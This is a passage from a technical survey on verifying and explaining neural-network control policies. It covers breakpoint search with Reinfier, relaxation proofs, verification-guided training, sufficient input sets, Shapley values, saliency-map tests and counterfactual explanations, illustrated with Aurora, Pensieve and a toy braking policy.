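For a template with several parameters, the usual version of the algorithm steps linearly through all of them but the last. At each combination it runs a binary search on the last parameter. If the earlier parameters take n₁, n₂, … values, and the last has a range of width R and a precision of p, the number of verifier calls is roughly

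n₁ × n₂ × … × (2 + log₂(R/p))

An example in Reinfier's instructions varies the parameter a from −0.7 to −0.3 in steps of 0.02, and b from 1 to 20 with a precision of 0.1. This takes about 20 binary searches of ten calls each, or 200 calls. A third parameter with 20 values would raise the total to 4,000.

How long this takes depends on the individual calls, which vary widely. Zangooei and colleagues allowed ten minutes per call, so 200 calls could take up to 33 hours. Easier searches finish much sooner. Dethise and colleagues had already searched for a single threshold in Pensieve, the smallest disturbance of its inputs that changes its decision. Their complete searches, to a precision of 0.001, took between 16 seconds and about nine minutes.

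A call that times out returns neither verdict. The published algorithm has no rule for this case, so its binary search, followed literally, would keep checking the same midpoint.

### The relaxation theorem

Binary search checks only a few values and uses the results to determine the answer for all the others. A theorem about relaxations shows when this is valid. One property is a relaxation of another if the first holds whenever the second does.

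**Theorem.** Let φ be the property P ⇒ Q and φ′ the property P′ ⇒ Q′. If every state in P′ is also in P, and every action in Q is also in Q′, then φ′ is a relaxation of φ.

**Proof.** Suppose φ holds, and take any state x in P′. Then x is in P, so by φ the action N(x) is in Q. Every action in Q is in Q′, so N(x) is in Q′. Since x could be any state in P′, φ′ holds.

The theorem also works backwards. If a relaxation is false, the original is false too, and the same counterexample breaks both.

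In the braking template, raising a removes slow cars from the condition without changing the required action, so the property gets weaker as a increases. The proof at a = 4.06 therefore also holds for every larger a, and the counterexample at a = 3.98 also holds for every smaller a. Nine calls determine the answer for all values from 0 to 10 except those in an interval less than 0.1 wide.

The theorem also implies that the verdict for such a template can switch at most once. If the verdict were Proven at one value and Falsified at a larger one, the original would hold but its relaxation would fail, which the theorem rules out. This argument does not depend on the network.

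### A template that defeats binary search

In other templates, a larger value does not give a relaxation. Suppose an engineer wants the braking policy to respond moderately at medium speed:

g in [a, a + 1] and v in [5, 6] ⇒ b is between 1 and 3.5

Raising a now moves the window of gaps instead of shrinking it, so some states stop meeting the condition and others start to meet it. Within the window, v − g runs from 4 − a to 6 − a. For b to be at least 1 everywhere, 4 − a must be at least 1, so a can be at most 3. For b to be at most 3.5 everywhere, 6 − a must be at most 3.5, so a must be at least 2.5. The property holds only for a between 2.5 and 3, so there are two breakpoints.

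The gap can be at most 8, so a runs from 0 to 7. At a = 0 some cars brake at the full level of 4, which is too hard. At a = 7 no car brakes. The property is Falsified at both ends, so binary search stops at once and finds nothing, just as it would if the property were false everywhere.

Linear search can miss the true region too. With steps of 0.8, it checks 2.4 and then 3.2, and both fail. Steps of 1 succeed only because a = 3 happens to lie on the region's edge. Any step of 0.5 or less will work, but an engineer who doesn't know the answer can't know that 0.5 is small enough.

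Adding a second parameter solves the problem. If the condition is that g lies in [a, c], then raising a or lowering c always removes states, so the theorem applies to each parameter separately. The property holds when a is at least 2.5 and c is at most 4. This answer is more useful than the first because it gives the whole range of gaps in which the policy brakes moderately. However, this method requires a separate binary search over one parameter for each value of the other.

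### Decision boundaries

With two open parameters, the breakpoints usually form a line. For the braking policy, consider

g in [0, c] and v in [a, 10] ⇒ b is at least 2

The critical state is now g = c, v = a, so the property holds when a − c is at least 2. All the breakpoints lie on the line a = c + 2, which Yang and colleagues call a decision boundary. Reinfier finds points on this line by stepping through one parameter and searching over the other, then fits a line to them. The verifier's guarantee applies to the values it checked, and the fitted line is an estimate for the others.

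Stepping through the first parameter avoids a weakness of some earlier methods, which used binary search to fix the parameters one after another. *Mining Parametric Temporal Logic Properties in Model Based Design for Cyber-Physical Systems* points out that fixing them in sequence gives one parameter priority over the others. In the braking example, an engineer might want a property that covers as many states as possible, with a large c and a small a. Fixing c first gives c = 8, which forces a = 10, while fixing a first gives a = 2, which forces c = 0. Both points are on the boundary, but neither shows where the rest of it lies.

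Yang and colleagues drew four boundaries for Aurora:

| Requirement | Open numbers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety: Aurora lowers its rate whenever at least half of all packets go missing | Lower limits for latency inflation (1 to 10) and latency ratio (1 to 100) | Straight boundary |
| Liveness: Aurora eventually raises its rate when no packets go missing | Exact latency inflation (−0.7 to −0.5) and latency ratio (1 to 20) | Straight boundary |
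| Robustness: the output stays within 0.5 of its value at inflation 2, latency ratio 2, send ratio 10 | Latency ratio (1.5 to 2.5) and send ratio (6 to 12), each give or take 0.005 | Three zones |
| Robustness: the output stays within 0.5 of its value at inflation −0.7, latency ratio 0.5, send ratio 1 | Latency inflation (−0.7 to −0.5) and latency ratio (0 to 5), each give or take 0.005 | Three zones |

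The robustness plots have three zones. The output stays close to its original value in a band, and on either side of the band it is too high or too low.

The boundary in the safety plot can never slope upwards, whatever the network does. Raising either limit removes states, so if the property holds at one point, it also holds at every point with larger limits. The boundary is also straight, which is a finding about Aurora, but only a modest one, because a ReLU network's output is linear wherever the same units are active.

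The liveness plot doesn't need a verifier. Its ranges have zero width, so each property covers a single state, with the same three statistics in all ten intervals. Computing Aurora's output once in that state shows whether the property holds. The last robustness plot starts from a latency ratio of 0.5, which a real connection cannot produce because the ratio is never below 1.

Dethise and colleagues used a solver to map Pensieve's decisions instead of testing values one at a time. They varied two inputs, the amount of buffered video and the network throughput, and fixed the rest. The solver returned every on-off pattern of neurons that leads to a given choice. Each pattern corresponds to a linear formula, from which they calculated the exact edges of one region of the map. With six seconds of buffered video and throughput below 1,250 kilobits per second, Pensieve always picked the lowest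 quality, 300 kilobits per second. Between the regions for 300 and 750 kilobits per second was one where it kept whichever of the two it had chosen last, which prevents the video from switching back and forth between them. The map is exact for the values at which the other inputs were fixed, but may differ at other values.

Some newer methods look for whole regions of states in which a policy breaks a property. Marzari and colleagues list several, including an exact one from 2020 and others that give up exactness or certainty. These methods don't depend on someone choosing a good template, but a breakpoint is easier to use because it is one number in units the engineer chose.

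### Does the intuitiveness examination test the policy?

Intuitively, Aurora should slow down more readily as a connection gets worse. Yang and colleagues turned this idea into an "intuitiveness examination", in which Reinfier steps through a parameter linearly and counts the breakpoints, the values at which the verdict changes. The policy passes if there is at most one, because more would mean that the verdict switches back and forth as conditions get worse.

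They asked four questions about Aurora, each with one number, var, between 1 and 100. In all four, latency inflation is close to zero.

| Required behaviour | What var sets | Breakpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora eventually lowers its rate | Smallest send ratio covered | 50.11 |
| Aurora lowers its rate at once | Smallest send ratio covered | 50.11 |
| The output stays below var | Upper limit on the output | 86 |
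| Aurora lowers its rate at once | Smallest latency ratio covered | 98.07 |

Aurora passed all four, but so would any other network. Raising var removes states from the condition in the first, second and fourth questions, and in the third it allows more actions. Each value therefore gives a relaxation of the one before, and the verdict can switch only once. (The first question concerns runs rather than single states, but the same proof works with "run" in place of "state".)

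Suppose, for example, that a badly designed braking policy sets b = 4 − 0.4v, so that the car brakes less the faster it goes. With the first template, "g in [0, 2] and v in [a, 10] ⇒ b is at least 2", the property fails for every a, because every version includes v = 10, where b is 0. The answer never changes as a varies, so there are no breakpoints and the policy passes.

The fourth question also seems to contain a misprint. The published range for the latency ratio is [var, 1.01], which is empty when var exceeds 1.01. A property that covers no states is always true, so the verdict could not change at 98.07. The upper limit was probably meant to be 100, as in a similar question elsewhere in the paper. With either limit, raising var only removes states, so the examination cannot fail.

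When delay is low and steady, Aurora is certain to slow down only above the breakpoint at a send ratio of 50.11, where about 98% of packets are lost. The third breakpoint implies that Aurora sometimes outputs values close to 86 even when at least half of all packets are lost. By Aurora's formula, such an output would more than triple the sending rate in one step.

In the fourth result, the verdict below the breakpoint is Falsified, which means that Aurora fails to slow down in at least one state. It may well slow down in most of the others, so the result does not support Yang and colleagues' reading that the rate falls "only when the latency ratio is significantly high".

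### Templates that a policy can fail

A real test needs a template in which larger values do not simply relax the property. A moving window works:

g in [0, 1] and v in [a, a + 1] ⇒ b is at least 2

For the original braking policy, this is false below a = 3 and true from there on. For the bad policy, b = 4 − 0.4v, it is true up to a = 4 and false above. Both have one breakpoint, so counting breakpoints still doesn't tell the policies apart. They switch in opposite directions, because the bad policy meets the requirement at low speeds and fails it at high ones. A test of intuition should therefore record the direction as well as the count. For Aurora, the equivalent would be to move a window of send ratios towards heavier loss and require that the rate goes down.

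Reversals within a window can still go undetected. The formula of Zangooei and colleagues is stricter because it compares the policy's actions in two states that differ in a chosen way. They applied it to a retrained Aurora with three hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and a history of three intervals. One property requires that if the share of packets that arrive rises by up to 0.01 and everything else stays the same, a clear increase in the sending rate must not become a clear decrease. A second property rules out the same reversal when the latency ratio falls, and a third requires that small changes in any of the inputs don't reverse the decision.

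Aurora failed this test. Three solvers verified all three properties when each input stayed within the middle 70% of its range. Over the full range, one solver found violations of all three, and the other two timed out. Because the network has nine inputs, the verified region makes up only about 4% (0.7⁹) of the volume of the input space.

The covered share of each range is an open parameter. Widening the ranges adds states, so by the relaxation theorem each of the three properties has exactly one breakpoint between 70% and 100%. A binary search could find each breakpoint if the solver finishes in time.

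Even this test checks only whether the policy responds in the right direction. Zangooei and colleagues point out that a policy which always returns the same action would pass.

### Using the gap in training

A breakpoint also measures how far a policy is from satisfying a property, which a plain "Falsified" does not. Yang and colleagues call this distance the gap. If z is the open parameter, the gap between a property φ and a network N is

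gap(φ, N) = min |φ[z] − φ′[z]|

where φ[z] is the value that the engineer wants and φ′ ranges over the breakpoints among φ's relaxations.

Suppose the output should be above 0 whenever the input is above 0, but the verifier finds that this is false. Reinfier then tries the weaker requirement that the output be above a, for a between −10 and 0. If the breakpoint is −5, the gap is 5. If this range has no breakpoint, Reinfier widens it to [−40, 0], and so on. Binary search is safe because lowering a only weakens the requirement. The gap uses only one parameter to limit the number of verifier calls.

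The gap depends on which parameter is changed. For example, the property that the braking policy brakes at level 2 or more whenever g is in [0, 2] and v is in [0, 10] is false. Raising the lowest speed until the property holds gives a gap of 4. Lowering the required brake level instead gives a gap of 2, because the level falls to 0 in some of these states. Gaps can therefore be compared over time for one property and one parameter, but not between properties.

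Yang and colleagues built the gap into a training program called Reintrainer, which repeats three stages:

1. The policy trains for several rounds. Whenever it breaks a property, the program lowers its reward.
2. Reinfier checks the properties. If it proves all of them and training has settled down, the program stops. Otherwise, it computes the gap.
3. Reinfier measures how strongly the output reacts to each input, and the program uses this and the gap to set new penalties.

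The penalty depends on how deep inside the property's region the violation occurs. In Mountain Car, one of the test tasks, a car at the bottom of a valley has to build up speed to climb out. The property forbids accelerating to the left when the car's position is between −0.6 and −0.4 and it is moving quickly to the right. A violation at −0.5 gets a larger penalty than one at −0.41, because −0.41 is nearer the edge of the region. The gap then scales all the penalties, so they shrink as the policy gets closer to satisfying the property.

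The paper uses a theorem from 1999 to argue that these penalties leave the best policy unchanged. The theorem covers extra rewards of the form γψ(s′) − ψ(s), where ψ is a score for states and s′ is the state after s. The penalties fit this form only approximately, because the derivation drops a term that it treats as small. If they fit exactly, a policy that had the highest reward but broke the property would still be the best policy after the change. The guarantee comes from the verifier, because training succeeds only once every property is proven. The program may reach its limit on rounds before that happens.

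It did happen on all six tasks in the evaluation. The table compares Reintrainer with ordinary training. Rewards are averages over 100 episodes, with standard deviations. B1 and B2 are standard problems from control theory, and Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm inside.

| Task | Required behaviour | Verdict after ordinary training | Reward, ordinary | Reward, Reintrainer | Training time in seconds, ordinary / Reintrainer |
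|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | No acceleration to the left when moving right at high speed | Falsified | −103.82 ± 9.37 | −101.92 ± 7.36 | 197 / 878 |
| Cart-pole | Push right near the left edge when the pole leans far right | Falsified | 500 ± 0 | 500 ± 0 | 60 / 192 |
| Pendulum | No large torque near the upright position | Proven | −142.90 ± 86.21 | −132.88 ± 85.83 | 150 / 809 |
| B1 | Reach the target eventually | Proven | −122.00 ± 0 | −119.14 ± 0.99 | 80 / 84 |
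| B2 | Reach the target eventually | Proven | −20.85 ± 0.88 | −20.77 ± 0.95 | 54 / 140 |
| Tora | Stay in the safe region | Falsified | −50 ± 0 | −50 ± 0 | 33 / 491 |

Reintrainer succeeded most clearly on the three properties that ordinary training missed, which its policies satisfied without losing reward. Trainify, an earlier method that also alternates between training and verification, missed the same three. On reward, Reintrainer tied with ordinary training on two of the six tasks, and the difference exceeded a standard deviation only on B1, so the table doesn't support Yang and colleagues' claim that Reintrainer "significantly outperforms" the alternatives in all cases. Training with Reintrainer took about as long as ordinary training on B1 and about 15 times as long on Tora.

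To find out which part of the method helps, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that adds the components one at a time. They used only the pendulum task and trained 20 policies for each version:

| Version | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −146.53 ± 7.36 |
| Fixed penalty for each violation | −153.65 ± 6.93 |
| Penalty by distance, added up over the inputs | −152.88 ± 10.60 |
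| Penalty by normalized overall distance | −148.61 ± 10.43 |
| The same, weighted by how strongly the output reacts | −151.94 ± 9.71 |
| The same, scaled by the gap | −144.79 ± 9.58 |

The version with the gap scored best, but its lead over each of the others is smaller than its own standard deviation. Averaging over 20 policies reduces the noise in each mean to about 2 points, so the lead of 8.9 over a fixed penalty is probably real, but the lead of 1.7 over ordinary training could easily be chance. The scaling factor in this experiment was 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), which lies between 0.5 and 1, so the gap could at most halve a penalty.

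The pendulum is also a task where ordinary training already satisfied the property, so the ablation shows how the components affect reward. It cannot show whether the gap helps a policy satisfy a property it would otherwise break.

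## Which inputs does a decision depend on?

Reintrainer weights its penalties by how strongly a policy's output reacts to each input. That is one sense in which a decision can depend on an input, but there are others. An engineer may also want to know how little an input has to change before the action does, or which inputs settle the action by themselves. For the braking policy at v = 10 and g = 1, where the brake level is at its maximum of 4, these questions have different answers:

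| Question | Speed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| How far can the brake level move if the input moves by up to 1? | 0 | 0 |
| How far must the input move to change the brake level? | Just over 5 | Just over 5 |
| How far must the input move to stop the car braking (b below 1)? | Just over 8 | No gap is large enough |
| Does the input's value alone guarantee that the car brakes? | Yes | No |

Small changes to the speed v or the gap g do not affect the brake level, because v − g is 9 and the level stays at 4 until that difference falls below 4. Someone who tried only small changes would wrongly conclude that the decision depends on neither input. A car at speed 10 brakes at every gap from 0 to 8, because v − g is always at least 2. A gap of 1 does not guarantee braking, since the car might be standing still.

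The answer also depends on how the action is defined. If the action is the exact brake level rather than whether the car brakes, speed alone no longer determines it, because the level is only 2 at v = 10 and g = 8.

### Sensitivity and importance

Yang and colleagues use "sensitivity" for the effect of a nudge of a given size and "importance" for how small a nudge can change the output. Reinfier finds both by searching for breakpoints. For a state x̂, one chosen input and a nudge of up to ε, the sensitivity is

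S(ε) = max |N(x) − N(x̂)|

where x ranges over the states that differ from x̂ only in the chosen input, by at most ε. The matching template requires the output to stay within d of N(x̂), with d left open. The breakpoint in d is the sensitivity. (One formula in the paper takes a minimum here, but its appendix defines sensitivity as the maximum, which is the version that fits the question.)

For importance, the allowed change in the output is fixed and ε is open. The paper's formula for this requires N(x) to differ from N(x̂) for every x in the range. No network can satisfy that, because x̂ is itself in the range and its output cannot differ from itself. The formula should read:

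for all x that differ from x̂ only in the chosen input, by at most ε, N(x) ≈ N(x̂)

This is Proven for small nudges and Falsified once the range includes a state with a clearly different output. The breakpoint is the smallest nudge that clearly changes the output. Yang and colleagues use its reciprocal as the importance score, so an input with a small breakpoint scores high. By the relaxation theorem, binary search is a valid way to find the breakpoint.

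Both measures were tested on Aurora in four states, where latency inflation was 0 and the latency ratio and send ratio were each 1 or 2. The tests used four sizes of nudge and four thresholds for a change in output, from 0.001 to 1. Latency inflation was the most sensitive and most important input in all four states. The order of the other two varied by state.

Yang and colleagues say the sensitivity results "reaffirm" the importance results, but the two are not independent evidence because both come from the same curve. For each input, the curve shows the largest possible change in output for each size of nudge. Sensitivity is the change at a given nudge size, while importance is based on the nudge size needed for a given change. An input whose curve is above the others everywhere will therefore rank first on both measures.

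The finding also may not hold for Aurora in general. Yang and colleagues suggest that latency inflation mattered so much because it started at 0, where a small change may be a sign that a stable connection is becoming unstable. The three statistics also have different scales, so equal nudges are not equally large in practice. Raising the send ratio from 1 to 2 means losing half of all packets, while a latency inflation of 1 means that delay grows by one second every second. Finally, in three of the four states, at least one of the ratios was 1, its lowest possible value, so nudging it in both directions included conditions that no real connection can produce.

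### Exact weights for every region

In a ReLU network, each input affects the output with a weight that stays fixed as long as the same units are on. In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini compute these weights for a whole range of states. They use a solver to list the on-off patterns, as in the map of Pensieve's decisions.

The braking policy has three linear pieces:

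| Where | Brake level | Weight of speed | Weight of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| v − g is at most 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v − g is between 0 and 4 | v − g | 1 | −1 |
| v − g is at least 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The state v = 10, g = 1 belongs to the last piece, whose weights are zero, as the nudges suggested. The table also shows where the weights stop being zero.

Dethise and Canini account for differences in scale by multiplying each weight by the width of the input's expected range. In the middle piece, this gives 10 for speed and −8 for the gap, so speed ranks slightly higher. These numbers are only for ranking the inputs, since the brake level cannot actually change by 10. If an input has no fixed range, they use its standard deviation in recorded data instead. The same adjustment would make the scores for Aurora's three statistics easier to compare.

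One test of the method used a network trained to imitate a known function of five inputs. The function used different inputs in different quarters of the input space, and in one quarter it returned the fifth input unchanged. The exact weights mostly ranked the relevant inputs highest, but in several small regions an irrelevant input outranked a relevant one. Because the weights are exact, these errors came from the network, which had learned the function imperfectly. With an approximate method, the errors could have come from either the network or the explanation.

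Dethise and Canini also used their weights to choose which inputs to keep when retraining a network. A model that predicts wine quality had a test error of 0.437 with all 11 inputs and 0.500 with the six that had the largest total weights. They did not compare this with six inputs chosen at random, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the weights identify the useful ones.

Their examples took between seconds and a few minutes to solve. The number of possible on-off patterns limits the method to fairly small networks, which they say excludes image and language models. Network size predicts running time poorly, because networks of similar complexity can differ greatly in how many patterns occur.

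### Sets of inputs that force the action

A weight describes what happens when an input moves a little. A sufficient feature set answers a broader question, because it guarantees the action however far the other inputs move. If E is the set and x̂ is the actual state, the requirement is:

for all x, if xᵢ = x̂ᵢ for every input i in E, then N(x) = N(x̂)

Here N(x) is the chosen action, such as "brake". A verifier can check a candidate set E by holding its inputs at their actual values and looking for a state where the network chooses a different action. If there is none, E is sufficient.

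The set of all inputs is always sufficient, but it explains nothing, so researchers look for small sets. A greedy method starts with all the inputs and tries to remove them one at a time, using one verifier call for each. For the car at v = 10 and g = 1, it can remove the gap, because at v = 10 the car brakes at every gap. It cannot then remove the speed, so the result is the set containing only speed.

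The greedy method finds a minimal set, from which no input can be removed, but a different set might be smaller. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small network with three on-off inputs, all on. The first two inputs together force the network's choice, but neither does alone, so they form a minimal set. The third input also forces the choice by itself, so it is the smallest set.

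A contrastive example is a set of inputs whose values can be changed to alter the action while all other inputs stay fixed. In the three-input network, the action can change only if the third input changes along with the first or the second. The minimal contrastive examples are therefore {1, 3} and {2, 3}.

Every sufficient set must share at least one input with every contrastive example. If it shared none, changing the contrastive inputs could change the action while the set stayed fixed, so the set would not be sufficient. Conversely, any set that shares an input with every contrastive example is sufficient. In the small network, {3} and {1, 2} each share an input with both contrastive examples, so both are sufficient. The smallest sufficient set can therefore also be found by collecting the contrastive examples and using a solver to find the smallest set that includes at least one input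 from each. This is often faster than a direct search because neural networks tend to be sensitive to small changes, which makes small contrastive examples easy to find.

### Sufficient sets for a whole run

In a closed loop, an input at one step can determine several actions. Suppose the braking car starts at v = 10 and g = 8, with the equations of motion given earlier. It brakes, reaches v = 8 and g = 6, and brakes again. The second decision on its own depends on both inputs, because a car at speed 8 doesn't brake at a gap of 8, and a car at a gap of 6 doesn't brake if it is slow. Over the whole run, however, the starting speed is enough to determine the actions. If the car starts at speed 10, then after one step its speed exceeds the gap by at least 1.5, whatever the starting gap, so it brakes again.

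Bassan and colleagues define a sufficient set for k steps in this way. It contains some inputs from each state of the run, possibly none from some states, and every run that agrees on those inputs must have the same actions. They compare four ways of finding such a set:

1. **One-shot.** The method unrolls the network for all k steps and explains the result as if it were a single decision. This covers all the connections between steps, but makes each query slow.
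2. **Independent.** The method explains each decision separately and joins the results. The combined set is sufficient but may be too large. For the braking car, it contains three inputs when one would do.
3. **Incremental.** The method starts with every input at every step held fixed and removes inputs from the first step, then the second, and so on. While it works on one step, the earlier actions are already guaranteed and the later states are still fixed, so only one action can change. Each query therefore needs only one copy of the network.
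4. **Reverse.** The method finds contrastive examples for single steps and works backwards to see whether the run could really produce them. Some work as they are, some require changes at earlier steps too, and some are impossible given what came before. A solver then uses the valid ones to find the smallest sufficient set.

For the braking car, the incremental method first removes the starting gap. It then removes both inputs at the second step, because the starting speed already guarantees the action there.

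The evaluation used two navigation tasks. In GridWorld, a policy with eight inputs moves an agent towards a target on a ten-by-ten grid. In TurtleBot, a policy steers a wheeled robot using seven distance readings, plus the angle and distance to its target. The networks were small, with two layers of 8 units for GridWorld and two of 32 for TurtleBot. Bassan and colleagues recorded 100 runs of each task, with up to 14 steps in GridWorld and up to 8 in TurtleBot. They also explained every shorter run that could be made by cutting steps off the end of a recorded one, which gave 931 cases for GridWorld and 647 for TurtleBot. The time limit was three hours per step.

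The table shows the search for the smallest sets. Times and sizes are averages over the cases that each method solved.

| Method | GridWorld: solved | Time | Inputs in set | TurtleBot: solved | Time | Inputs in set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 29.8% | 405 s | 14 | 27.1% | 2,228 s | 6 |
| Independent (no guarantee of smallest) | 98.3% | 4 s | 35 | 100% | 77 s | 17 |
| Incremental | 17.9% | 1,396 s | 7 | 28.8% | 637 s | 6 |
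| Reverse | 99.7% | 39 s | 7 | 96.8% | 267 s | 5 |

Only the reverse method both guaranteed the smallest set and solved nearly every case. Its speed advantage is probably larger than the average times show, because the other two guaranteed methods left most of the hard cases unsolved, and their averages exclude those cases. It is unclear why the one-shot sets for GridWorld are twice as large on average as the reverse method's. Both methods should return the smallest set, and the difference in which cases they solved hardly explains the gap.

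If any minimal set will do, the incremental method is a good choice for GridWorld, where it took about 1 second on average, compared with 304 seconds for the one-shot method. The speedup was much smaller for TurtleBot, where the incremental method took 764 seconds and the one-shot method took 1,084.

In one eight-step GridWorld run, 5 of the 64 inputs were enough to determine the whole path. Most of them gave the agent's location at the first step. The small sets for TurtleBot are partly due to the choice of runs, in which every step except possibly the last was a turn on the spot. When the robot turns by 30 degrees, each distance reading moves to the neighbouring sensor, so most of the next state is already known. Driving forward would reveal new distances and might require larger sets.

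### Tracing a plan back to its first state

Bassan and colleagues allow a set to include inputs from any step. In *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023) use only facts about the first state, and ask which of them force an entire sequence of actions. They study planning problems with no randomness, where the effects of every action are known.

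The running example is Yvette, a traveller who has to pay at a toll gate and has neither cash nor a pass. On a sunny Friday, the policy sends Yvette to a cash machine to withdraw money and then on to the gate. The algorithm tries to remove each fact in turn. It can remove "Friday" because no decision depends on the day, but it must keep "sunny" because the policy would have Yvette buy an expensive pass online if it were raining. The weather has no obvious bearing on how to pay a toll, so its presence in a minimal set is a useful warning.

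Selvey and colleagues carry the remaining facts forward through the known effects of each action and check every decision separately, which avoids unrolling the network. When an action overwrites a fact, its original value can no longer matter, so the algorithm stops checking it. The number of checks is at most the number of actions times the number of facts.

On four standard planning tasks, this was 5 to 10 times faster than unrolling. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between two rooms, most explanations contained about a quarter of the input facts. The longest plan explained had 41 actions, and explaining it took 1,442 calls to the solver. The method does not handle actions whose effects depend on the state, and some problems still exceeded a four-hour limit.

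A sufficient set can include inputs that matter only in states that never occur, because the guarantee covers every combination of values for the free inputs. Selvey and colleagues note that rules about which states are possible can make explanations much simpler, but their fast method may then return a set that is not minimal.

### Dividing the credit with Shapley values

Computing a verified set takes seconds to hours even for small networks, so many researchers instead score each input using a limited number of queries. The best-known scores are Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. Suppose two parties have 49 seats each in a parliament of 100 and a third has 2. Any two parties can form a majority, so the Shapley value gives each a third of the credit, although one is much smaller.

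To apply this to a policy, let f(C) be the expected output when only the inputs in C are known. The credit for input i is the average change in f when i becomes known, over all the orders in which the n inputs could be revealed:

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [f(C ∪ {i}) − f(C)]

The sum runs over all sets C that do not contain i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four fairness requirements: the scores add up to the whole difference, inputs with equal effects get equal scores, an input with no effect gets a score of zero, and when games are added together, each input's scores are added too.

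For the braking car at v = 10 and g = 1, suppose unknown inputs are equally likely to take any value in their range. The expected brake levels are:

- 1.62 if neither input is known
- 3.75 if only the speed is known
- 2.8 if only the gap is known
- 4 if both are known

Speed gets ½ × [(3.75 − 1.62) + (4 − 2.8)] = 1.67, and the gap gets 0.72. Together they account for the whole rise from 1.62 to 4.

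These scores depend on what replaces the unknown values. If the gap usually lies between 0 and 2, as it might in a traffic jam, the credit for the gap drops from 0.72 to exactly 0, even though the policy and the state are unchanged. A Shapley value therefore describes a decision relative to a chosen background, and is incomplete if reported without it.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, describe two common ways to fill in unknown inputs. One draws them from their overall distribution, which can produce combinations of inputs that never occur. The other draws them only from values that occur together with the known inputs. *ReShap* (2026), which applies Shapley values to policies with many inputs and several actions, warns that hiding inputs carelessly creates states unlike any the policy has encountered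 and makes the resulting scores unreliable.

Beechey and colleagues also argue that earlier work was often unclear about what it was explaining. Their framework, SVERL, separates the agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and predictions of those outcomes. At a speed of 10, for instance, the gap doesn't affect whether the car brakes, but anyone predicting a crash would need to know it. A score for the prediction could therefore make the gap seem decisive in a choice it didn't affect. To explain behaviour, SVERL measures how much an action's probability changes from when none of the inputs are known to when all of them are, and divides that change among the inputs.

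An exact calculation needs f for every subset of the inputs. Aurora's 30 inputs have about a billion subsets, and each requires an average over the missing values. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2025, addresses this problem for SVERL's scores. SHAP is a widely used tool for estimating Shapley values. LIME, also popular, fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs at sampled points around one input. Both were designed with classifiers in mind, but Saulières includes work that applies them to policies.

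Bassan and colleagues tested whether the inputs that LIME and SHAP rank highest force the action. In each case, they took as many of each tool's top-ranked inputs as the verified set contained. For single decisions, LIME's inputs were sufficient in 15% of GridWorld cases and 20% of TurtleBot cases, and SHAP's were sufficient in 2% and 23%. For runs of two or more steps, neither tool's inputs were sufficient in more than 2.1% of cases at any length, and neither tool's were ever sufficient for runs of six or more steps.

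This was a demanding test because the tools had to find a sufficient set with no unnecessary inputs. It also measured something they were not built for, since the Shapley values for the braking car are correct even though they give credit to the gap, which isn't needed to force braking. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that the top-scoring inputs caused the action whatever the other inputs were.

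Sampling can also make the scores change from one run of the tool to the next. Dethise and Canini explained the same point 200 times and found that the scores from LIME and SHAP varied, while their exact weights did not. They also showed that exact weights can expose networks deliberately trained to fool such tools.

### Do saliency maps survive a test?

For policies that take images as input, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect the output. This is a form of sensitivity analysis for thousands of inputs at once. Some methods compute the map from the network's gradients, which measure how much the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel. Others blur a patch or cover an object and record how much the output changes.

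*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined 46 claims from 11 papers that used these maps to explain policies. All 46 treated the highlighted areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested at all, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

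A map by itself cannot support such claims, because blurring a patch changes the pixels but not the situation in the game. The blurred image may also be one that the game could never show, and the network's output for it may be meaningless. Atrey and colleagues therefore change the game itself. They turn each claim into a prediction that names the highlighted objects, what the agent has supposedly learned about them and the behaviour that should result. They then move the objects and check whether the highlights move with them.

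In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Skilled players dig a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. In one test, Atrey and colleagues examined the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. A saliency map of one frame highlighted the area around a tunnel, which seemed to support this explanation. If the explanation were right, the map should also highlight a tunnel elsewhere. But the pattern did not carry over when they mirrored the bricks, when they mirrored the ball and paddle as well, or when they shifted the bricks sideways.

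The result doesn't prove that the agent never aims at tunnels. The agent may have learned about tunnels only in certain places, or the map may not accurately reflect what it has learned. In either case, the original map was not good evidence for the general claim. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting explanations, which then need separate tests. Such tests require a simulator whose contents can be edited. They used Toybox, a set of Atari games rebuilt for such experiments.

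## What would have made the policy act differently?

Moving the bricks in Breakout tests an explanation by changing the situation. In a counterfactual explanation, the change and its result are the explanation. An engineer can ask which changes to the situation would have made the policy act differently, or what would have happened next if the policy had taken a different action.

In the braking car example, the policy brakes at level 3 when the gap is g = 3 and the speed is v = 6. It would not have braked if the gap had been slightly above 4 and the speed slightly below 5. We can also ask what would have happened if the policy had acted differently in the same situation, again assuming that the car ahead stands still. If the policy had left the brakes off for one step, the gap would have shrunk to 1.5, and full braking at the next step would still have prevented a crash. After two steps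 without braking, the gap would have been 0.

### The nearest input with a different action

Many changes to the situation would have changed the action, so most methods look for the smallest. The braking policy stops braking when v − g falls below 1. The closest point on the boundary v − g = 1 is g = 4, v = 5, at a Euclidean distance of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The policy still brakes at that point, where the brake level is exactly 1, so the nearest counterfactual lies just beyond it. If only the speed changed, it would have to drop by just over 2.

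Reinfier, the breakpoint tool of Yang and colleagues, looks for such inputs with boxes. The box around the actual state x̂ has a half-width εⱼ for each input j, and the verifier tries to prove that no input inside it produces the target output ŷ:

for all x with |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ| ≤ εⱼ for every j, N(x) ≉ ŷ

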